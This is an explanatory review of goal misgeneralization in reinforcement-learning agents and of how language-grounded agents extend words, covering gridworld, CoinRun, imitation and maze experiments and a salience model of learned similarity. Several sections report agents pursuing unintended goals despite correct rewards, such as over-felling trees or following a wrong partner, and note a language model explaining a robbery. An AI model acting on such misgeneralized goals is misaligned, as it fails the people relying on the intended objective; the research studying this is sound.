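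The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps and tested it in episodes of 200. Shields were very important in the short episodes, when monsters were still present. In the longer test, the agent kept collecting many extra shields after the last monster was gone, though it also collected apples. A second agent, trained in episodes of 100 steps, switched almost entirely to apples once the monsters were gone.

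The second agent shows that the task is learnable and that an agent can respond to the absence of monsters. The first agent had much less experience of a board without monsters. It may have learned that shields are always worth having, or that it should keep some in reserve in case a monster appears. It collected a large surplus, so it was probably not just keeping a modest reserve. A clearer test would be to start the agent with plenty of shields and see whether it leaves the ones on the board alone, as it should if it only keeps a reserve.

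In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by felling trees and keeps learning while it acts. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online post by the researchers who ran the experiment, reports that the agent learned to fell trees as fast as possible until none were left, although the best policy would have been to fell them sustainably. The trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered, but it could not have recovered if the researchers had made the loss of the trees permanent.

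Felling trees as fast as possible is the wrong aim because they regrow much more slowly once the stand is cleared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stand of ten trees replaces a felled tree every ten steps, while an empty field grows a new tree only once in 1,000 steps. An agent that fells only the replacements gets 100 trees in 1,000 steps. One that clears the stand immediately gets ten, then waits about 1,000 steps for another.

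This case fits the group only loosely, because felling a tree is itself rewarded and only speed is a means to more reward. It also has no separate test world. While the agent is still clumsy, felling faster brings more reward. As it becomes more skilled, it fells enough trees to cause a shortage, and the same habit then fails. The loss of the trees rules out "keep the forest productive" as the rule the agent had learned by then. It does not show whether the agent would have preferred speed even after experiencing a shortage, or had not yet learned that trees could run out.

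### Someone to imitate

Shah and colleagues' agent that followed a misleading partner from penalty to penalty came from earlier work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) had trained agents, which had a memory unlike the Procgen agents, to learn a route by watching someone else and to remember it afterwards.

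Each correct sphere earns a reward of +1 and each wrong one earns −1. The hidden order repeats and works in both directions, so with *n* spheres an agent that picks an order at random is right with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!, which is one in three with four spheres and one in twelve with five. A partner that knows the order is therefore very useful. In training, the scripted expert bot was visible only some of the time, which encouraged the agent to remember what it had seen.

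The agent learned to imitate its partner accurately. Across 1,000 trials, every complete circuit it made went in the direction the partner had shown. Plots of single episodes show what happened when the partner went wrong. In one, the partner took a correct route for 900 steps and then an incorrect one, and the agent kept following. In another, the partner took an incorrect route and disappeared halfway through the episode, and the agent went on to repeat it alone.

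These episodes rule out several rules the agent might have learned. If it had learned "visit the spheres in the correct order" or "follow the partner while doing so earns reward", it would have stopped following once the penalties began. "Stay close to the partner" cannot explain why the agent continued alone. "Copy the scripted bot" is too narrow, because the agent also learned from recordings of a human player. DeepMind's own summary, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), describes the goal as "follow the red agent". But the colour may matter only to human viewers, because the agent's sensor, as Bhoopchand and colleagues describe it, reports colours for the spheres but not for other players.

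The agent may still have learned either of two rules, to follow a remembered path through the landscape or to follow the remembered order of the spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish between these, and suggest moving the spheres when the partner disappears without changing their order. An agent that remembered the path would then go to the old locations.

The same learning method could also produce a more independent agent. In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and finally to find the correct order by trying out possibilities, without needing the bot. When the researchers kept making the worlds harder as the agent improved, it did not reach this last stage and continued to rely on its partner. The researchers were not surprised that it also copied mistakes, since it had trained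 only with near-perfect partners. They suggest training with a mixture of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with different aims.

### Were these worlds built to mislead?

The agents went wrong partly because researchers arranged for them to do so. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, which recounts some details from memory, describes how much adjustment the DeepMind examples needed. In early versions of Monster Gridworld, the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. In other versions, it moved almost at random, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning a route helped little.

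Tree Gridworld began as a never-ending version of the same game. The researchers could not find a learning algorithm that worked in it, and got their result only after removing the shields. They also tried many other ideas that never worked well enough to publish.

The imitation case needed no such adjustment. It appeared in work with another purpose, and Shah and colleagues describe it as an example they "didn't design". CoinRun falls somewhere in between. According to *CoinRun*, the game exists to measure how well agents generalise, but Shah and colleagues note that the standard version always places the coin at the far right. Later researchers only had to move the coin to expose this misleading regularity.

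Even a fully constructed case can disprove a general claim. The CoinRun agent was skilful and had a correct reward, but it did not go to the coin, so skill and a correct reward do not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Constructed worlds also make it easy to check that the reward was correct, because it is a short rule that anyone can read. This is much harder with systems trained on human judgements. The DeepMind post gives the example of InstructGPT, a language model that would explain how to rob a grocery store. Its trainers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, and they guessed that some raters would have scored this answer highly and others poorly. It is therefore unclear whether the model had learned the wrong goal or had been rewarded for this behaviour.

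A small artificial world also allows a controlled comparison. The two agents in Monster Gridworld were trained in episodes of different lengths, and only the one trained in short episodes kept collecting shields in large numbers. This is good evidence that short episodes caused the behaviour in that world.

We cannot use these seven published cases to estimate how often robots will learn the wrong rule. Researchers chose most of these worlds because they expected to see the effect there, and they left out attempts that did not show it clearly. The effect also depends on the number of exceptions in training, and a designer who wants a clean demonstration has good reason to leave them out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the effect is also possible with a few exceptions, but their theorem does not show how often ordinary training has so few.

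Results can also vary by chance within a single world. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Anyone who had trained only that agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other 511. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several seeds in each of their experiments, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain their results, but this doesn't show that their worlds are typical.

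In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for research into how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice. Answering that would require a sample of training projects chosen without regard to whether they showed the effect. Brown and Young have since examined over 100 ways of training agents, each in more than 250 test environments, but the environments were simple mazes designed to study how goals generalise.

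## How does an agent that is taught words decide what they cover?

In those mazes and games, only the reward identified the target. Trainers can also name the target, but this helps only if the agent has learned what the name covers. If a household robot hears "ball" only in rooms where the ball is red, round and by the door, it could take the word to refer to any of these features.

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind studied agents that started without any words and learned them by acting in simulated rooms. The researchers controlled every word and object the agents met, so we can see what widened or narrowed a word's meaning. Many robot policies now start instead from models that have already learned from text and images.

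### Learning words from rewards

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, gave their agents written instructions such as "pick the pink striped ladder". The agent sees the room from where it stands and has to walk to the right object. The room might also contain a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush, and choosing any of these brings a negative reward. Penalties for choosing the plain ladder discourage the agent from reading the instruction as "any pink ladder", and penalties for choosing the chair discourage it from reading the instruction as "anything pink and striped".

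The agent is a single neural network with parts for vision, language and movement, and rewards adjust all of them together. This training links each word to the thing or action it refers to, and that link is called the word's grounding. The agent contains no readable definition of "ladder". *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) explains that neural networks have learned connection weights where classical linguistics has explicit rules.

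In a test with 59 words and two objects per room, an agent trained on reward alone learned nothing in millions of episodes. Agents learned fastest when they also practised several prediction tasks, such as predicting the next image from the current one and predicting the instruction from what was in view.

The trained agents could also follow instructions that used colour-shape pairs they had never been taught. Hermann and colleagues taught them 40 shape words and 13 colour words but left out about a tenth of the pairs. Both objects in each test room matched left-out pairs, so an agent could not succeed just by rejecting the familiar one.

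Agents' ability to extend words to new cases varied more with comparative words. After learning "larger" and "smaller" on ten shapes, including chairs and guitars, an agent applied them almost perfectly to five others, including ladders and mugs. After learning "lighter" and "darker" on seven colours, an agent did clearly better than chance on four new colours but was not fully reliable. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a few colours may not be enough for an agent to work out how the human sense of light and dark corresponds to an image's pixel values.

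### Is a dax a shape or a colour?

All of those tests had a right answer. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) also taught agents words whose meaning the training left open. They adapted a 1988 experiment with children by the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones.

The agent receives a single word and faces two objects at the other end of a room. It gains 10 points if it bumps into the right object and loses 10 if it bumps into the wrong one. Each colour word appears with objects of various shapes, and each shape word with objects of various colours, so the agent can work out what these words mean. But the nonsense word "dax" always appears with a black pencil, and the agent sees no other pencils or black objects, so "dax" could mean "pencil", "black" or "black pencil".

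In the test, the agent receives the word "dax" and has to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Neither blue things nor forks appeared in training, and the agent does not learn from the test. The researchers scored each choice of the pencil as +10 and each choice of the fork as −10, then averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes. If the agent chooses the pencil in a share *p* of the episodes, the average is

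10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

An average of 0 means no preference, and −5 means the agent followed colour three times out of four. The result depended on which other words the agent had learned.

| Shape words taught | Colour words taught | How the agent extended "dax" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Strongly by colour |
| 8 | 8 | By colour |
| 20 | 0 | By shape |

The researchers taught "dax" in the same way each time. The agent that had learned only colour words followed colour, as expected, since it had never needed to tell shapes apart. The agent with equal numbers of shape and colour words also followed colour, which is more informative because its vocabulary favoured neither feature. Hill and colleagues suggest this is because colour is directly available in each pixel's red, green and blue values, while the network has to work out shape from many pixels. In a modified version of the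 agent, colour words drew more on the early layers of the vision network and shape words more on the later ones, which fits this explanation. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, which received no words, likewise preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

The experiment doesn't show whether the shape bias came from having more shape words or from having no colour words, because the researchers changed both at once. Training one agent on eight shape words alone, and another on 20 shape words and eight colour words, would help separate the two effects. The published curves also average the best five of 16 training runs, so they are better evidence of what this kind of agent can learn than of what it usually learns.

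A bias of this kind can be useful. Agents that already knew 20 words learned new ones faster than agents that knew two, even though both groups could already see and move. Hill and colleagues think this may be partly because the network comes to specialise in the features its words have referred to so far, which leaves fewer candidates for the next word. The same specialisation would mislead the agent if the next word referred to something else.

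### Children who call every animal a dog

Children's experience also affects how they extend words. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) summarises two findings. Landau and colleagues found that two- and three-year-olds extend a new noun to objects of the same shape, not the same size or texture. Smith and colleagues later spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for categories defined by shape, and the children then extended names for new objects by shape too.

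In *Simulating Early Word Learning in Situated Connectionist Agents* (2020), a later version of their study, Hill, Clark and colleagues favour the view that children's shape bias comes from experience, and note that American children hear shape words more often than colour words. The agents show that experience can be enough to produce such a bias, but not that it does so in children. The agents needed thousands of rewarded episodes to start learning words, whereas a child can learn a name from a single experience.

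A toddler who calls every four-legged animal a dog has over-extended the word. *Logical word learning* describes a computer model that learns family words by weighing possible rules, and that over-extends them less as it sees more examples. Within the first five examples of "uncle", its rule is a reasonable guess that covers everyone in the learner's parents' generation. By 14 examples it no longer applies the word to women, and at about 33 its usage looks much like an adult's.

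Over-extensions also tend to follow perceived similarity. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), artificial learners whose perception was fixed in advance easily learned a label that covered a wide but coherent category, but performed close to chance when a label covered an arbitrary collection of dissimilar things.

Children's naming errors are only partly comparable to the agents' errors. *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence* points out that children understand more words than they produce, so a child who says "dog" on seeing a horse might still point to the right animal if asked for the dog. DeepMind's agents only responded to words, so their errors resemble pointing to the wrong animal.

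More recent image-and-text models are closer to people in the weight they give to an object's structure. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five models and 30 people an object with a nonsense name, followed by an altered version, and asked whether the name still applied. Both groups objected most to changes in structure, such as missing parts. Changes of colour made almost no difference to most models. But the models extended the names too far. Halfway through a series of 20 increasingly severe changes to an object's shape or parts, people on average disagreed that the name still applied, while most models were neutral or agreed.

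Some of this may come from a general tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one model pairs of completely different objects, it agreed 30% of the time that both could have the same name.

### One object or a whole category?

A new word may refer to one particular object or to everything of its kind. Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, using an agent that had an added memory and could learn a name from one encounter. In the first half of an episode, the agent looks at three objects and receives a nonsense name for each, as in "This is a dax". The program then moves the objects and asks for one by name. It assigns new names in every episode, so the agent cannot learn a permanent meaning for "dax" and has to learn how to use a new name.

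In a changed version of the task, the agent learned names for three objects from unfamiliar categories and had to pick up a different member of one of those categories. It succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. During training, it had always had to pick up the same object it had just seen, so treating a name as covering only that object had earned as much reward as treating it as covering the whole category.

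Another agent trained with different members of the same categories in the two halves of each episode. It succeeded 88% of the time in the same test, again with categories that were new to it. The researchers had changed only which objects appeared in training, and this changed how far the agent extended new words. They had not defined "dax" for it or told it that names cover categories.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the training world determines what a word covers. When training used an equal mix of shape and colour words, the training world left this open, and the learner's own bias determined it.

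### Lifting and putting

The same question applies to verbs, because an agent that has learned to lift some objects may or may not apply "lift" to others. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the term systematicity for a related ability in people: anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Researchers have long disagreed about whether neural networks can generalise in this way.

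In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to find 43 objects in a 3D room and to lift 31 of them. The agent had to come within two metres of an object and keep looking at it to find it, and hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds to lift it. The 31 objects were mostly household items such as mugs and combs, and the other 12 were mostly vehicles, including a bus and a helicopter. When the researchers asked the agent to lift one of the 12, it did so with near-perfect accuracy.

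In a second experiment, the agent learned to lift all the small objects but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. When it was then told to put the others there, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers caution that handling objects is much simpler in this world than in reality. The movements needed to lift an object do not depend on its shape, so the agent could use the same ones for a mug and a helicopter.

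The researchers wanted "lift" to extend to every object, so they counted this as a success. As with the household robot's tomato, the same behaviour would have been a mistake if they had left the 12 objects out of the lifting lessons for being fragile.

### Why the kind of world matters

Hill and colleagues also built a flat grid version of the putting task. In both worlds the agent practised putting only three objects on the bed, and the researchers tested it with seven others that it had learned to lift. In a simpler task, they asked the agent for an object by a new combination of colour and shape. The results below are averages over five agents.

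| Task | World | Accuracy on untrained instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Grid, fixed view from above | 91% |
| Colour and shape | 3D room | 97% |
| Putting | Grid, fixed view from above | 40% |
| Putting | Grid, view centred on the agent | 60% |
| Putting | 3D room | 63% |

The small difference in the colour and shape task could be due to chance. In the putting task, most of the gap between the grid and the 3D room disappeared when the view moved with the agent. A centred view also hides parts of the room, which might have forced the agent to remember more. To check this, Hill and colleagues enlarged the centred view until the whole room was always visible, and accuracy was still 64%. They concluded that keeping the agent in the same place in its own image helps. With a fixed view, "carry this to the bed" looks different depending on which square of the grid the agent is in.

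Seeing objects from varied views may also help. Hill and colleagues compared an agent that walked towards two objects with a nearly identical network that saw only a still image and had to answer "left" or "right". On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent was right every time and the still-image network was right 80% of the time. They attribute this to the many views the agent gets of each object as it moves. But the still-image network also learned from correct answers instead of rewards and saw the objects only from a distance, so the variety of views may not explain the whole difference.

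The number of objects the agent practises with seems to matter too. In the 3D room, its accuracy at putting was above 90% after practice with about 20 objects, but 63% after practice with three. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the total number of objects.

Agents did not need regular, well-formed instructions to generalise. In another grid task, agents received no language and had to discover from reward which type of object to collect. They also handled new combinations of colour and shape far better than chance.

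### "Find something that is not a teddy"

Negation was much harder to extend. Hill and colleagues first taught an agent to follow positive instructions, such as "find a teddy", for every object in the experiment. For only some of the objects, they also taught it negative instructions, which told it to find something that was not, say, a book. The room then contained a book and one other object, and only the other object earned a reward. They then gave the agent negative instructions about eight objects, including the teddy, that it knew only from positive ones.

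Each room contained two objects, so an agent that chose at random would be right half the time.

| Words taught with "not" | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on new words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The agent performed perfectly on the six words it was trained on but did worse than chance on new ones. When told to find something that was not a teddy, it went to the teddy more often than to the other object.

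Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had not learned "not" as a separate operation. The six training objects were a basketball, a book, a bottle, a candle, a comb and a block. "Not a book" could therefore serve as a name for the other five, and the agent could get every training episode right by learning six such names. Learning them would not have taught it how to respond to "not a teddy". "Teddy" on its own had always meant going to the teddy, which may be why the agent went to the teddy more than half the time when told "not a teddy".

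A simple calculation can estimate how often the agent ignores or applies "not". Suppose it ignores "not" in a share *q* of the tests, always getting those wrong, and chooses at random in the rest. Its accuracy is (1 − *q*)/2, so an accuracy of 40% means that *q* is 20%. Suppose instead that it applies "not" correctly in a share *r* of the tests and chooses at random in the rest. Its accuracy is (1 + *r*)/2, which makes *r* 20% after training on 40 words and 56% after 100. By this measure, even the agent with the most training applied "not" to new words only a little more than half the time. Some of its remaining errors were probably unrelated to new words, since it also made mistakes on 9% of the instructions it had trained on.

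More words probably helped because memorising a separate list for each word becomes harder as the lists grow, while a general operation stays the same size. But much of the 100-word list was furniture and appliances, so the kinds of object changed along with their number.

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, challenged the idea that negation needs about 100 examples. They found the same failure in a grid world, where agents that had trained for too long treated "not copper" as a single word for all the other training objects. To avoid this, they tested each agent regularly on a separate set of objects and kept the version that did best.

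To check whether agents were following instructions, the researchers compared the agents' rewards in two conditions. In one, the instruction pointed to an object that brought a reward, and in the other, to an object that brought a penalty. An agent that follows instructions should earn much more in the first condition. The researchers scaled the results so that a randomly moving agent would score 1.

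| Training with "not" | Instruction points to the reward | Instruction points to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 objects, trained to the end | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 20 objects, best version kept | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| 6 objects, best version kept | 3.52 | 3.49 |
| 6 objects, best version kept, vision network matched to the grid | 2.20 | 0.44 |

With 20 objects, the agent that trained to the end earned more when the instruction pointed to the penalty, so it tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. Keeping the best version from training instead of the final one corrected this. With six objects, the same kind of network collected plenty of reward, but the instruction had almost no effect on its behaviour. Only a vision network whose output matched the squares of the grid learned to apply "not" to new objects from so few examples.

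The number of words needed therefore depends on the network and on when training stops. However, León and colleagues could match the network to the grid because they knew the size of its squares, and a camera image of a real room has no such squares. They also needed six more objects, and the correct responses to them, to choose the best version. This gave them another way to convey what they meant by "not", even though the agent never trained on those objects.

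Negation is still difficult for robot policies that start from pretrained models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, found that three such policies succeeded on about 1% to 15% of negated instructions after training on positive instructions alone, and on 69% to 89% after training on both kinds.

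## Why does an agent treat one object as like another?

When DeepMind's word-learning agents had learned as many shape words as colour words, they applied a new word to objects of the same colour. The researchers found this only by testing the trained agents. To predict an agent's behaviour, we need to know beforehand which objects it will treat as similar. Brown and Young derived a measure of similarity from the choices of 298 maze agents, and it predicts fairly well which unfamiliar objects an agent will go to. But it describes only one kind of network in one kind of maze, and agents in another maze have shown the opposite preference.

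### What the agents chose

Brown and Young's agents learned to reach a goal object in randomly generated mazes of eight by eight squares. The 12 goals combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of every agent on a second goal, which was always red or black. The main analysis covered the resulting 96 two-stage agents and the original 12. The researchers trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, a second object with no effect on the reward.

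For the tests, they added green objects and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects make 276 pairs.

Each agent had earned reward for only one or two objects, but the agents' choices among the rest were largely consistent. Brown and Young calculated scores for the objects, and these predicted the preferred one in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the calculation, not counting near-ties. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores sets the probability of each choice. The scores can predict new pairs only if an agent's choices are consistent. For example, an agent that favours crosses over rings and rings over diamonds must also favour crosses over diamonds.

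The researchers then averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature to see how much that feature mattered. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. The maze walls are also black, and agents that had trained on black goals relied on shape instead.

There were exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Feature salience, or how readily a learner picks up a feature, can therefore differ as much between two shapes as between shape and colour.

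Most agents did not go to everything they saw. On average, an object scored lower than reaching no object. Training on a greater variety of features led agents to pursue a wider range of objects.

### What earlier training leaves behind

An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had brought any reward in the second stage. To see whether this was typical, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed in only one feature of the first goal. Agents valued that feature much more at the end of training because their first goal had included it.

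Earlier learning can also interfere with later learning. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone did. Across the two-stage agents, when both goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than usual.

The agents' reward during training suggests why they treat one object as like another. It often dropped when the goal changed, then quickly recovered. In some cases it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent already followed. Such an agent already reaches the new goal, so reward does little to make it learn anything else about that goal.

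Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If a rat has learned that a light signals food, and the experimenter then sounds a tone along with the light, the rat learns little about the tone. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of conditioning, an animal learns in proportion to the gap between the reward it receives and the reward it expected from all the signals present. This model inspired Brown and Young's own model.

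### A model of learned similarity

The latent policy gradients method predicts an agent's choices from its training history. A policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust a policy to increase its reward. The agents' networks have 4.8 million adjustable numbers, but the method simulates training with only ten hidden, or latent, numbers, written **w**.

Each object is a list **φ** of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and zeros elsewhere. The value of an object to the agent is

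v(**φ**) = **φ** · S**w**

where S is the saliency matrix, a grid of numbers that is the same for all agents. "Value" here describes the agent's choices and implies nothing about what it feels or wants. If a maze contains objects A and B, the agent reaches A first with probability

p(A) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator allows for episodes in which the agent reaches neither object.

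The simulated training adjusts **w** to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A second term, with strength τ, favours some randomness and keeps the goal's value from growing without limit. Without a distractor, each adjustment to **w** is a multiple of Sᵀ**φ**, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

Training on one goal also changes the value of every other object **φ′**. If training continues until the adjustments stop, the change is

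change in v(**φ′**) = (1/τ − old v(**φ**)) × (**φ′** · SSᵀ**φ**) / (**φ** · SSᵀ**φ**)

The first factor is the goal's shortfall, the amount by which its value still had to rise. The fraction is the share of that rise that carries over to the other object. S appears twice because Sᵀ turns the goal's features into a change in **w**, and S turns **w** into a value for the other object. The agent therefore treats two objects as alike to the extent that training on one raises the value of the other, and SSᵀ measures this similarity.

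Brown and Young found the S that best fitted all the agents' choices. The diagonal of SSᵀ then gives the salience of each feature.

| Feature | Salience |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Filled circle | 2.77 |
| Green | 2.75 |
| Black | 1.59 |
| Hollow diamond | 1.45 |

Red lies below "cross" and above "diamond", which is consistent with the two agents' opposite preferences. With the full matrix, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the rise in value and a red ring 25%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 42% and a red ring 47%, so colour matters slightly more than shape for the diamond.

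The off-diagonal entries show how training on one feature affects the value of another, an effect Brown and Young call feature confusion. The solid diamond's entry with the filled circle is 1.28, but its entry with the hollow diamond is almost zero. The ring is closer to the hollow diamond (0.73) than to the filled circle (0.25). The agents seem to have grouped these objects partly by whether they were filled in, though nobody designed this grouping or gave them a word for it. A person would probably group the objects by outline.

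### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. Every shape has a salience of 3, every colour has a salience of 1, and no feature is confused with another. All values start at zero, and training continues until the goal's value is 4.

Training on a red cross divides the 4 points in proportion to salience, so "cross" gets 3 and "red" gets 1. A blue cross is then worth 3 and a red ring is worth 1. Leaving out episodes in which the agent reaches neither, it chooses the blue cross with probability

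exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.88

Suppose the agent then trains on the blue cross. That object is already worth 3, so its value has to rise by only 1. "Cross" gains 0.75 and "blue" gains 0.25. If the agent had trained only on the blue cross, "blue" would have gained 1. The table also shows two agents that trained on a red cross and a red ring in opposite orders.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
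|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 1 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Blue cross only | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.75 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.75 | 0 | 2.25 | 3 |

"Red" keeps its value of 1 during training on the blue cross, which matches the persistence that Brown and Young observed. "Blue" gains little, which matches the inhibition.

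The last two agents were taught the same goals in different orders and learned different values. The one that finished with the red cross values it at 4 (1.75 + 2.25) and its old goal, the red ring, at 4.75, so it would choose the ring about 68% of the time if it met both. When the goals share no feature, such as a red cross and a blue ring, the order makes no difference in this example. Order likewise strongly affected Brown and Young's agents only when the two goals shared a feature.

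The example also suggests an answer for the household robot. Its score for the red ball by the door was *r* + *s* + *d*, and reward determined only the sum. If the robot's network learned in the same way, each feature's share of that sum would be proportional to its salience. The robot would then respond to redness, roundness and position together, with unequal weights.

### How well the model predicts

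Brown and Young compared the full model with simpler or different versions. They measured error as the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. In a harder test, they fitted each version only to agents trained on one goal, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained on two.

| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error when predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents |
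|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, without confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Considers only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The version that considers only the last goal does worse than every other version except guessing, which is further evidence that early training has lasting effects. When the model has seen all the agents, it does only slightly worse if it ignores the order of the stages. Order clearly matters in some cases, such as a red diamond followed by a red cross, but it explains only a small part of the differences among agents.

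The full model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young left out a quarter of the training histories and predicted them from the rest, the error rose only slightly, to 0.153. No model that adds up a separate value for each feature could bring the error below 0.125, even if fitted directly to each agent's choices. The full model therefore achieves about 89% of the improvement over guessing that is possible for a model of this kind. Giving each object its own score, fitted directly to each agent, lowers the error to 0.092. Some preferences must therefore depend on combinations of features, such as a liking for red crosses beyond what "red" and "cross" contribute separately.

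These results come from one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this, since chance differences should average out. That argument works for the general effect of shape and for persistence, but it is weaker for a single agent, such as the one trained on the red diamond, because another seed might have produced a different preference.

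S also comes from the agents' choices. It can predict the effect of a new training history in these mazes, but it does not explain why a cross is more salient than a diamond. Finding S for a new network or a new world would require training agents and measuring their choices again.

### How colour won in another maze

In Langosco and colleagues' maze, an agent trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it chose by colour rather than shape. Agents in Brown and Young's mazes usually chose by shape instead.

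One likely reason is that the shapes were hard to see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that in a maze of 25 by 25 squares, the shrunken image left each square only two or three pixels wide. The objects that remained visible covered one to four pixels, too few to show much of a shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, each square is 16 pixels wide.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because most agents still chose the gem after Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the shapes visible. The two researchers traced much of the preference to how a computer stores colour, using more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes. Each image consists of three grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, an object is invisible in any channel that its colour does not use.

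| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel and earn the same reward. If it relies on the green channel, it cannot see a red line and goes to the yellow gem instead. An observer would conclude that the agent cares about colour more than shape, but the agent has detected only one object. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, the same agent can see both and may well prefer the line.

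To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, changing only the seed. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other.

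The remaining 44% must have other causes. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned about both shape and colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red channel shows the target. They expected these agents, which had no choice of channel, to generalise as intended. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. Both objects are visible in the red channel, so the choice of channel cannot explain the split, which the researchers leave unexplained.

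The backgrounds also affected the results. In the original mazes, the background textures contained unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which could make one colour channel more useful than another. With plain black backgrounds, the results for red lines and green lines became much more alike. In principle, a background could even reverse a preference. Against white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, so an agent that relied on that channel would treat them as the same.

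The two sets of results are compatible because the salience of colour and shape depends on the network, the size and background of the objects, and the colours that the researchers chose. Brown and Young's red, green and blue each use a separate channel, whereas yellow overlaps with both red and green. The studies also used different networks, and neither varied these factors one at a time to find out which reverses the preference.

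Two agents with identical training can also differ by chance in what they treat as similar. An agent that relies on the green channel treats yellow as similar to green, while one that relies on the red channel treats it as similar to red. Brown and Young fitted one matrix to all their agents, so it describes what is typical of them and would miss such differences.

### Do agents prefer simple rules?

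A more general explanation would be that agents learn the simplest rule that earns the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post about CoinRun and similar cases, suggests this as a guess and reports no experiments. For CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". A network presumably needs fewer weights to encode the simpler goal, which leaves the other weights free to vary. More settings of the network would therefore produce the simpler goal, so training would be more likely to end at one of them.

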